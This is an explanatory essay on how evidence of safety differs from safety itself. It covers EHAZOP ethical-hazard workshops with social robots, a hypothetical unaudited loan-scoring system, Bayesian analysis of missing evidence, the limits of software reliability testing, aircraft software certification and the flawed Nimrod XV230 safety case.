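Menon and colleagues tried EHAZOP in two workshops. One took place in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, where five university researchers, with backgrounds from architecture to robotics, worked with ARI, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. The other was a half-day session at a girls' school in Hatfield. Thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 worked with Pepper, a smaller humanoid. Both groups assessed the same three functions:

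- The robot reminds the user to take medication at a set time.
- The robot works out from the user's activity and expression that they are lonely, and offers to set up a video call with a relative.
- After a period in which the user hasn't moved, the robot suggests stretching exercises, watches the user do them and gives feedback.

The combined results list sixteen entries, most of which match hazards in BS 8611, but three were new. In what Menon and colleagues call *erosion of confidence*, a user may start to doubt their own feelings because the robot keeps prompting them to socialise. In *cultural flattening*, a user comes to see the robot's prompts as the customs of a culture they ought to join, and loses touch with their own. *Lack of associative control* arises because the robot offers company as a cure for something bad, which may change how the user thinks about company. Both groups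 also noticed that some cultures value stillness and silence more than the robot's prompts allow for. The pupils noticed this sooner, which Menon and colleagues attribute partly to the different make-up of the groups.

The listed hazards differ in how much they depend on belief. "Lack of privacy" means that the robot's monitoring compromises the user's privacy, which can happen without the user knowing. "Deception" means that the user wrongly believes the robot is monitoring them, so correcting the belief would remove the problem. "Loss of trust" means that the user no longer trusts the robot to do its job, which could happen even if the robot were perfectly reliable. Whether an ethical hazard depends on what people know therefore varies from one hazard to another.

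Eighteen people are too few to show how well the method works. Menon and colleagues call the results a proof of concept, and neither group had time to cover all the guide words and functions. Of the half-day workshop participants who answered the relevant question, 75 per cent thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. Nobody compared them with a similar group using another method, so this figure only measures their impressions. Menon and colleagues tested CHAZOP separately, with fiction writers in Belfast, and left a trial of the whole process for future work.

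Another problem is that the method depends on what users expect, but the researchers and schoolchildren in the workshops had to imagine what someone who relies on a medication reminder would expect. They imagined the harms as well. The workshops produced a useful list of things that could go wrong, but did not measure whether any of them happen, how often, or how badly they affect people.

### Three arguments and a loan

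In the literature review of *X-HAZOP*, Menon and colleagues write that "the perception of bias can cause ethical harm regardless of its objective presence". This is the claim that matters most for ensurance and assurance, but the workshops didn't test it, and bias isn't among the sixteen entries.

At least three arguments could connect ethical harm to missing evidence. They support different conclusions and have different origins:

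- The argument from *perception* is in the literature on BS 8611 and EHAZOP. Believing that a system is biased can hurt people.
- The argument from *evidence* is a reconstruction from hazards which that literature lists. Some goods, such as transparency, accountability and informed consent, consist partly in people having evidence.
- The argument from *risk* comes from moral and legal philosophy, and applying it to unaudited software is a reconstruction. Exposing people to a risk that nobody has justified may wrong them even if no harm follows.

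An invented ethical counterpart to the undocumented pump is a lender's software for scoring loan applications. The software is fair, in the sense that people who are equally likely to repay have the same chance of a loan, whatever their sex or ethnic group. But nobody has ever audited it, and the lender doesn't know whether it is fair. The software has no body, but teams can also apply EHAZOP to a disembodied AI, according to Stories and Computing, a web page that describes the method.

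### Perception

A loan applicant belongs to a group that local banks used to turn away. The lender refuses her because she already has large debts, and would have refused anyone with the same debts, but it doesn't give a reason. She concludes that the lender's software marked her down because of her group. She feels humiliated, stops applying elsewhere, and tells her sister not to apply either.

BS 8611 gives humiliation and being disregarded as examples of ethical harm, so under the standard she may well have suffered one. The rest of the argument is that her belief that the software was biased caused the humiliation, and that she could come to that belief even though the software was fair.

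Menon and Rainer credit the 2023 edition of the standard with the view that perceiving a hazard such as bias can itself be an ethical harm, even if the hazard never materialises. The 2016 edition already had a subclause on protection against the perception of harm because, according to the trade guide, perceived harm can trigger fear and stress. For example, a pedestrian who leaps out of the way of a self-driving car is frightened even if the car would have stopped in time.

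*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) describes Purrble, a small plush animal designed to help children manage their emotions. It seems anxious, with a fast vibration like a heartbeat, and seems to calm down when a child cuddles it. It contains a simple counter that might add one point for a touch on the back and subtract twenty for being turned upside down. Any appearance of life or emotion comes from the child's imagination. Purrble's makers say that it meets international toy safety standards, but Winfield and colleagues also consider whether a child might feel compelled to look after it. Because the toy has no needs, this hazard arises only from how children perceive it.

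It is therefore hard to deny that perceptions can do harm, but it is less clear that assurance would prevent that harm. That depends on whether applicants believe the software is biased partly because evidence is missing, and whether evidence would change their minds. This is plausible for the refused applicant, since the lender gave her no evidence. But another applicant might trust the lender completely and suffer no distress, while a third might distrust every audit the lender could commission. It is also unclear whether distress at imagined bias wrongs people in the way that actual bias does.

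### Evidence

The argument from evidence doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Winfield and Winkle provide much of the material for it, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves. Their ethical risk assessment covers RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear that recognises a child's face, tells stories, sings songs, and lets parents watch and listen through it. They list "lack of transparency" as one of the hazards. If RoboTed harmed a child and had no record of its actions, it would be hard or impossible to find out why. Winfield and Winkle rate this risk as high, and the risk of an overheating battery as medium. They propose a secure data logger inside the toy, an "ethical black box", that stores only the last few hours of data.

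The hazard is present from the day someone buys a RoboTed without a logger, even if that bear never hurts anyone. A realist about safety would call such a bear safe, but on Winfield and Winkle's list it still has an ethical hazard, which is the missing evidence.

The same pattern recurs elsewhere in the assessment. To protect privacy, Winfield and Winkle ask for "auditable measures" to ensure that the manufacturer deletes a child's recordings immediately. Deleting the recordings is ensurance, and making the deletion auditable is assurance. They also worry that a child won't be able to tell whether her parents are listening. She might confide something she wants to keep from them or, when they aren't there, tell the bear something she hopes they will hear. They propose a notification when the parents' mode comes on and the use of the parents' own voices in place of the bear's, which would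 give the child evidence of who is listening.

Winfield and Winkle value the data log because it helps people investigate accidents. The pump's file is useful in the same way, and a defender of the separation can easily accept this. According to the reconstructed argument, however, evidence is part of transparency and not just a means to it, because to be transparent is to have workings that the relevant people can find out about. Likewise, a lender is accountable for a refusal only if it can explain the refusal in a way that others can check, and nobody can give informed consent without the relevant information. BS 8611 lists informed consent among its concerns, and the EHAZOP workshops recorded that a user may never have agreed to a robot's monitoring, or may have forgotten agreeing.

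EHAZOP finds these gaps easily in the loan example. NEVER raises the question of what happens if an applicant expects an explanation and doesn't get one. MORE AUTONOMY raises the question of what happens if she expects a person to make the final decision and the software makes it alone. Suppose the refused applicant isn't upset, but asks the lender whether its software treats people like her fairly. An honest lender would have to say it doesn't know. If she is owed a better answer, the lender has failed her in a way that fairer software wouldn't fix, because the software is already fair and treated her correctly.

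Ensurance and assurance can't be completely separated for these goods, because producing evidence is part of providing them. But this conclusion doesn't extend to fairness, since the unaudited software is still fair even though it lacks accountability and some transparency. Anyone who claims that the software must be unfair, or that fairness also consists in evidence, needs another argument.

The goods also require different amounts of evidence. A patient can give informed consent to an untested drug if the doctor explains that nobody has tested it. Similarly, the lender could tell applicants that nobody has audited its software and offer them a decision by a member of staff instead. An applicant who chose the software would have consented without assurance that it was fair. Her consent would mean less if the lender's staff took three months to reach a decision and she needed the money this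 week. Accountability is harder to satisfy, since the lender could admit that nobody has checked its system and still be unable to answer for what it does.

### Risk

The philosophical debate about risk concerns conduct of all kinds. If a man drives through a village at night with his eyes shut and happens to hit nobody, most people would say he did something wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether he also *harmed* the people he endangered, who may never find out.

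Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that being exposed to the risk of a bad outcome is itself a harm, distinct from the harm of the outcome. On her view, people have an interest in not facing such risks, and exposure sets that interest back even when all goes well. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk can reduce a person's autonomy by narrowing their options. Someone who lays traps across a field takes safe routes away from a walker, even if the walker misses every trap.

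Thomas Rowe objects in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2021) that a harm must interfere with someone's interests, and that a risk alone does not. If the risk is a degree of belief, it describes somebody's state of mind and doesn't change the endangered person's life. If it is an objective chance and the harm never happens, their life is also unchanged. The fear a risk causes, or what someone gives up to avoid it, can interfere with their interests, but these are effects of the risk rather than the risk itself.

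Rowe's objection, if it succeeds, shows that risk isn't a harm. Imposing a risk can still be wrong, because people can wrong each other without causing harm. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary has wronged the friend, even if nothing ever comes of it. But imposing a risk can also be justified, and *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives urgent medical procedures and careful driving to the shops as examples. Whether it is wrong depends on whether the person imposing the risk had a good enough reason and took enough care.

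Suppose the lender could have afforded an audit but carelessly skipped it. It then used software that, for all it knew, discriminated against thousands of people. Whether the applicants faced a *risk* of discrimination depends on which meaning of probability we use. In the physical sense they didn't, because the software treats equally creditworthy people alike. They were like walkers in a field that nobody had checked for traps and that contained none. Every route was open to them, so Oberdiek's point about lost options doesn't obviously apply. If risk means the probability that the available evidence supports, the applicants did face one. Given what the lender knew, there was perhaps a one-in-five chance that the software was biased.

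The argument from risk therefore applies to the fair system only if risk depends on evidence, as the epistemic view of safety holds. Rowe's objection is strong here, because the lender's ignorance made no difference to how the software scored anyone. The more defensible complaint is about the lender's conduct, because it gambled with the applicants' interests when it could easily have found out whether they were in danger. That complaint seems right, and the applicants could make it even though the system turned out to be fair.

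But the same complaint applies to physical hazards. A hospital that connects a patient to the undocumented pump without testing it gambles with her life in the same way. The argument is therefore a reason to care about assurance in general, but not to think that ethical hazards are special.

### Where the arguments disagree

The three arguments are worth separating because they lead to different verdicts once the lender's behavior changes. In each version below, the software is still fair, and any genuine audit finds it fair before the lender uses it.

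| What happens | Do applicants suffer from perceived bias? | Do applicants have the evidence they are owed? | Has the lender gambled with their interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody audits the software, and it never occurs to applicants to worry | No | No | Yes |
| The lender publishes a forged audit, and applicants believe it | No | No | Yes |
| The lender commissions a genuine audit and keeps it secret | Possibly | No | No |
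| The lender publishes a genuine audit, and applicants don't believe it | Yes | Yes | No |

The forged audit addresses perceived bias as effectively as a real one would, at least until someone exposes it. So the argument from perception supports *reassurance*, meaning whatever makes people feel confident. It supports assurance only to the extent that honest evidence is the best way to reassure them. The secret audit satisfies the argument from risk, because the lender has taken proper care, but it gives the applicant no more evidence than before.

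Only the argument from evidence makes assurance part of what the lender owes its applicants, and it also affects who must receive the evidence. Engineers often write an assurance case for a regulator or a customer, who can study the details on everyone else's behalf. A regulator's approval might give the refused applicant some reason to trust the software. But if the lender owes her an explanation of her own refusal, it must still give her one that she can understand and challenge.

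## When missing evidence is a sign of danger

Missing evidence lowers the probability that a system is safe only if the evidence is more likely to be missing for an unsafe system than for a safe one. When a hospital finds no safety file for its pump, or a loan applicant learns that nobody has audited the lender's software, the gap is sometimes a bad sign. But if the file or audit is equally likely to be missing whether or not the system is safe, its absence doesn't change that probability.

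This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information. Let *S* stand for "the pump is safe", *U* for "the pump is unsafe" and *M* for "the evidence is missing". Then

*P*(*S* given *M*) = *P*(*M* given *S*) × *P*(*S*) / [*P*(*M* given *S*) × *P*(*S*) + *P*(*M* given *U*) × *P*(*U*)]

*P*(*S*) is the prior probability of safety, before the hospital learned of the gap. The probabilities of safety here are degrees of belief, not physical tendencies of the pump.

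Suppose the hospital starts with a prior of 0.9, because nine in ten second-hand pumps of this type have turned out to be safe. It commissions a test campaign. The campaign succeeds, meaning that it produces the evidence the hospital asked for, with probability 0.8 if the pump is safe and 0.1 if it is unsafe. This time it fails. A safe pump had a 0.2 chance of that result and an unsafe one a 0.9 chance, so the probability that the pump is safe is now

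0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.27 ≈ 0.67

The pump is still probably safe, but the chance that it is unsafe has more than tripled, from 10 to 33 per cent. A successful campaign would have raised the probability of safety to about 99 per cent. Weighted by how likely each result was beforehand, the two possible probabilities of safety average exactly 90 per cent, which is where the hospital started. Anyone who would gain confidence from a success should therefore lose some after a failure.

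Suppose that nobody tested the pump because the only suitable laboratory had burned down. The fire was equally likely whether or not the pump was safe, so the probability that it is safe stays at 0.9. But manufacturers may also skip tests because they are careless or because they suspect what they would find. If they skip testing for 30 per cent of safe pumps and 60 per cent of unsafe ones, the probability falls to 0.27 / 0.33, or about 0.82. The hospital is right to be more worried, even though it has learned only about the manufacturer's behaviour and nothing about the inside of the pump.

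### Why the evidence is missing

The hospital therefore needs to know why the evidence is missing. Nobody may have looked for it, or the test may have been unable to settle the question. A test that could have shown safety may have failed to do so, or somebody may be withholding the results.

| Why there is no evidence of safety | Chance of this if the pump is safe | Chance of this if it is unsafe | Probability of safety, starting from 0.9 |
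|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked, for unrelated reasons | Equal | Equal | 0.90 |
| Nobody looked, and makers of unsafe pumps skip tests more often | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| The test was too short to settle it | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.90 |
| A capable test campaign failed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| The manufacturer ran that campaign and withheld the result | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The last row assumes that the manufacturer publishes nine in ten of its successes and one in five of its failures. If it published every success and hid every failure, its silence would be as bad a sign as a failed campaign, and the probability would drop to 0.67. If it never published anything, its silence would not change the probability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that safety engineers need to counter "market-driven incentives to secrecy". Such incentives give manufacturers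 of good products an innocent reason to keep quiet, which makes it harder to infer anything from silence.

An outsider often can't tell which row applies. The hospital may know only that there is no file, and must weigh each explanation by how likely it is. Asking the manufacturer takes much less work than testing the pump, and even a refusal is informative if manufacturers with good results usually answer.

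The hospital should also avoid counting the missing file twice. If the nine-in-ten figure came from second-hand pumps that had all lost their files, it already reflects whatever a missing file implies.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

For systems that must almost never fail, most practical tests are too short to provide much evidence of safety. Suppose a safe flight-control computer fails once in a billion hours and an unsafe one fails once in a million. Engineers run a computer for 1,000 hours without a failure. A safe computer would pass this test 99.9999 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 99.9 per cent, so if the engineers were 90 per cent confident beforehand that the computer was safe, the result should raise their confidence only to about 90.01 per cent.

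A simple calculation gives the length of test that would be enough. If failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Engineers can claim 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ if a system failing at that rate would have had no more than a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

e^(−λ*t*) ≤ 0.05, so *t* ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

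The test must therefore last about three divided by the target failure rate. For one failure per billion hours, that is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. The earlier figure of 115,000 years would give only even odds of another equally long run without failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that an annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also lists three billion hours.

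*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, does this calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. This is a lower bound, because any death would raise the number of miles needed. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

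In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly". He points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in less than six months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. He is right that a larger fleet would need fewer years, but it would still have to drive the same number of miles, and 100,000 cars on public roads are no longer a trial before release. The miles also count in full only if the cars and the way people use them stay the same throughout. Strigini, to whom Jones was replying, accepts that this assumption is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a check on claims that would be too optimistic even in the best conditions.

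In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, engineers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

The paper finds an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month in service, and engineers can test one every tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. Flight-control software processes ten or more inputs a second, so engineers can't speed up its testing this way. A reactor's shutdown system is a better candidate because it acts only in an emergency. About 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 10,000. Faster computers have made such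 testing easier since 1993, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers then have to worry more about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

### Two shortcuts that don't work

Software often becomes more reliable as engineers find and fix its faults. Butler and Finelli extrapolate from this improvement using data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet their target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

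Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing has diminishing returns. Testing tends to first reveal the faults that cause the most failures, so later faults are harder to find and fixing them makes less difference. In their data from a military-style command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out would take another long test run.

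The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

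Engineers can't establish independence by testing either, at least not at the required level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, while two versions fail together once in ten million hours. They could test for a century and probably see no shared failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the rate of shared failures by a factor of several hundred.

### Starting with some confidence

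These calculations treat the software as a sealed box, although its engineers usually know a good deal about how they built it. Littlewood and Strigini show how much that knowledge matters. Their formula extends the 50–50 rule given earlier to runs of any length. If people start with no relevant knowledge, and a system runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

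*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000 without failure, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. People can justify a claim about a period much longer than the test only if they already have strong grounds for believing it. For example, engineers who test for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that the system has even odds of lasting a million essentially have to believe this before they start.

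Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use prior knowledge without claiming too much of it. Engineers don't have to say how probable every possible failure rate is. In the simplest version they state only their confidence, *p*, that the system has no faults, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Rushby gives the probability that the system survives *n* demands (occasions on which it has to work) as

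*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)^*n*

where *q* is the probability that a faulty system fails on each demand. The first term doesn't shrink as *n* grows, because a system without faults never fails.

Nobody knows *q*, so the method looks for the value that makes the future look worst after a successful test. If *q* were high, the system would probably have failed the test. If *q* were tiny, it would do little damage later. The worst value lies in between, where a fault is rare enough to get through the test but common enough to cause a failure afterwards. For a system that has survived *r* demands, the guaranteed probability of surviving *m* more is the lowest value, over all possible *q*, of

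[*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)^(*r*+*m*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)^*r*]

Here are the results for four levels of prior confidence:

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Guaranteed chance of surviving any future run, with no testing | After a clean test, guaranteed chance of surviving a run of the same length | After a clean test, guaranteed chance of surviving a run ten times as long |
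|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 96% |

The tenfold figure given earlier for the documented pump comes from the bottom row. Most of the 96 per cent confidence in that row was there before the test, as the second column shows. The test usefully removes a little over a quarter of the remaining doubt, but the result depends mostly on *p*. In the top row, where engineers have no prior confidence, the method provides no guarantee, however long the test.

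A more recent version, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), lets engineers give probabilities for several ranges of failure rate if they have strong evidence for those ranges. The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with those probabilities. Salako and Muhammad stress that this conservatism is "relative, not absolute". The most pessimistic beliefs for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another, so engineers can't use a single cautious prior for every claim.

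### What critics say about the priors

One possible reason to be 95 per cent sure that a large program has no faults is the record of the method that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of *n* previous projects, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Eighteen successes out of eighteen would justify 95 per cent confidence. However, the projects must be similar, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Each earlier product must also have reached the required level to count as a success, and people can learn whether it did only after very long use.

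In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers still weren't collecting the necessary data. For example, nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" about programs turned out to be false. But they do think *p* is the right kind of number to ask for. Good practice consists largely of preventing, removing and ruling out faults, so following it is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it fails at some particular rate.

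Other criticisms concern the assumption that demands are independent. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that under some conservative priors, additional failure-free runs eventually reduce confidence that the failure rate is low enough. Roughly, if successes can come in long streaks, a pessimist can attribute a clean record to a streak from a system that isn't quite good enough.

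Daniels and Tudor reject the usual statistical models for most software because those models depend on a constant chance of failure. They imagine a program that counts its runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows. It would run correctly 65,535 times and then fail. Another program, which mishandles leap days, would run for 35,040 hours without trouble if started on 1 March 2016, then fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor allow that the chance of failure might be constant for simple software that stores nothing between runs, such as some safety interlocks.

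These examples undermine the last two columns of the table but not the second. A program without the leap-day fault will survive the leap day, so the guarantee of at least *p* still stands. The safety argument therefore depends even more on *p*. Machine learning makes *p* harder to justify, because engineers train the system on examples and often can't explain why it works. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such systems may therefore not qualify for conservative Bayesian inference.

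### The record of aircraft software

Civil aircraft are a good test of this, because regulators have had to certify their software without statistical proof. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at the target rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a single system would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Even if engineers achieved the target, "we would not know of our achievement" until after a great deal of use.

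Regulators rely instead on DO-178C, a set of guidelines for developing aircraft software, and its predecessor DO-178B. The guidelines require evidence of careful work, such as reviews, tests and checks that each stage of the design matches the one before. The most critical software must meet 71 objectives, and people independent of the developers must check 33 of them. The guidelines do not convert this work into a failure rate, and say that the available methods for predicting one don't deserve confidence.

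In 1993, Butler and Finelli warned that without a major change in how engineers designed and verified life-critical systems, "major disasters are almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". Aircraft software has done much better than that. Daniels and Tudor report that, with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to DO-178B software failing to meet its requirements. Rushby (2015) also says in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software.

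Both statements exclude accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheels were carrying weight, as its requirements specified. At São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran the runway after the pilot moved only one of the two thrust levers to the position that the requirements specified for both. Daniels and Tudor put the 737 MAX in the same category, because MCAS followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Passengers need both the requirements and the code to be safe, so excluding these accidents gives aircraft software a better record than the aircraft that depend on it.

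Even the good part of the record does not show that each type of aircraft has met the target. Rushby reports that the A320 family had made 62 million flights by about 2017, or 93 million hours at 90 minutes each. If no coding fault had caused a catastrophe in that time, engineers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in 31 million hours. That is impressive, but still about thirty times the target rate of one in a billion hours. The whole fleet could fly enough hours to support the target rate, since 27,000 jets each flying 3,000 hours a year would reach three billion hours in 37 years. But those hours would come from many different programs, in many versions, so a clean record would support a claim about their average failure rate but not about the next program's.

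Rushby argues that certification makes more sense if we drop the hourly failure rate. The underlying requirement is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. If following the guidelines justifies 90 per cent confidence that the software has no relevant faults, the formula gives at least a 90 per cent chance that it never fails, however long the fleet flies. Rushby presents this as a plausible after-the-fact explanation of why certification has worked. The record fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since software with a few faults that very rarely cause failures might have done equally well so far.

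Daniels and Tudor conclude that nearly 30 years of service have shown the guidelines to be sufficient for certification. Tudor's company sells tools for formal verification, which they recommend, but their praise for the guidelines doesn't depend on those tools. A bigger problem is that they also warn against exaggerated confidence in the service history of individual products. Their argument from the guidelines' service history is also statistical, and it relies on the assumption that future software will resemble past software. That assumption is reasonable for another conventional airliner from an experienced manufacturer but, as Rushby points out, much weaker for new kinds of system or new methods of assurance.

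The record therefore supports fairly high confidence that experienced organisations following the guidelines will write conventional aircraft software that meets its requirements. It can't show how much each of the 71 objectives contributes, because there is no comparable fleet with software developed without some of them.

Regulators can usefully interpret missing evidence about a new airliner. The manufacturer won't have statistical proof of a failure rate of one per billion hours, but no manufacturer has that before an aircraft enters service, so its absence is no reason to think the aircraft is unsafe. If the manufacturer couldn't produce the records that DO-178C calls for, regulators should worry, because competent manufacturers can almost always produce them.

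## Whether assurance work makes systems safer

We can't tell from the record of aircraft software which certification tasks prevent accidents and which only produce paperwork. The same doubt applies to assurance in general. Finding the undocumented pump's lost file would not change the pump. But if engineers found a sticking sensor while producing that file and redesigned the sensor, their assurance work made every pump they built afterwards safer. Assurance can also protect patients by keeping a dangerous pump off the ward.

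Assurance work can also do harm. Nurses may watch a pump less closely because it has a thick safety file, and the money spent on the file might have bought a better alarm. So although safety and evidence of safety differ, producing the evidence can make a system more or less safe. Engineers disagree about how often each happens, which is a factual question.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The best-known example of assurance going wrong is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. One Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and the government published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

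*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the last minutes of the flight. Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker aircraft, the crew received a fire warning. They sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar airfield, but they couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all fourteen people on board.

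The Nimrod had a "cross-feed" duct that carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. The duct ran close to fuel pipes, according to an account of the accident from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979, and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. In the Review's executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay next to a fuel tank, and caught fire on the hot ducting.

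Regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002, so that engineers would find and deal with catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. The safety case concluded that the Nimrod was safe.

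They had listed a fire starting at the duct as hazard H73, but BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified". In all, 40 per cent of the hazards were left open and 30 per cent unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, the company deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer at handover meetings in 2004 and gave the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without having read any of the reports. The ministry's team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards, and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that Baber, who led the team, later said they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". He thought a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

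Haddon-Cave says that the whole process was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it sounds because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the RAF had flown Nimrods much more intensively since the late 1990s. As with self-driving cars, past hours count in full only if the system and its use stay the same. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

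The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have pointed this out, but according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave's conclusion supports both sides. He says that if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care, the fire risks would have been identified and dealt with, and XV230 would not have been lost. It is plausible that good assurance work would have made the aircraft safe, since H73 was already on the list, but this assumes that the ministry would have acted on a better report. The Review's thirteenth chapter, reproduced by a veterans' association as *XV230 Chapter 13*, describes how managers paid too little attention to warnings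 from 1998 that shrinking resources threatened the fleet's safety, so they might have neglected a good safety case as well.

It is also hard to say whether the bad safety case made the Nimrod more dangerous. The duct had been there for decades, and the RAF might have kept flying the aircraft in the same way without any safety case. Haddon-Cave believes that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. For XV230, there is stronger evidence that the safety case wasted the best chance to find the danger than that it made the aircraft more dangerous.

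### Confidence without the ability to find danger

Drew Rae and Rob Alexander describe a more general problem in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017). They call a safety activity *probatively blind* if it gives people more confidence in safety than its ability to reveal real dangers justifies. Examples might include an audit that checks only whether documents exist, or a meeting where people sign a report they haven't read.

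Bayes' theorem shows how such activities can raise confidence more than the evidence justifies. Suppose a hospital is 90 per cent confident that a pump is safe, and asks a committee to review it. The committee approves 99 per cent of safe pumps, but also 97 per cent of unsafe ones. Its approval should raise the hospital's confidence only to about 90.2 per cent. If the hospital becomes 99 per cent confident instead, nearly all of the increase is false assurance.

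The hospital may never discover that the committee approves almost everything. Nine times in ten the pump is safe, so the approval seems correct. Only an accident, or a test with a pump known to be faulty, would reveal the problem. A probatively blind activity can therefore last for years and gain a good reputation.

The approval of the Nimrod's safety case looks like an example of an activity that couldn't reveal danger, since people who had not read the reports would presumably have approved them whatever they contained. But the earlier analysis could reveal at least some dangers, because it had identified the duct as a hazard. Engineers should redesign or drop an activity that can't reveal danger, but when one has revealed a danger, they need to make sure that someone with the authority to act hears about it.

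Haddon-Cave cites a similar case from before the Nimrod, quoting evidence from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. They also seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate, so a railway operator could pass an audit by following a poor one.

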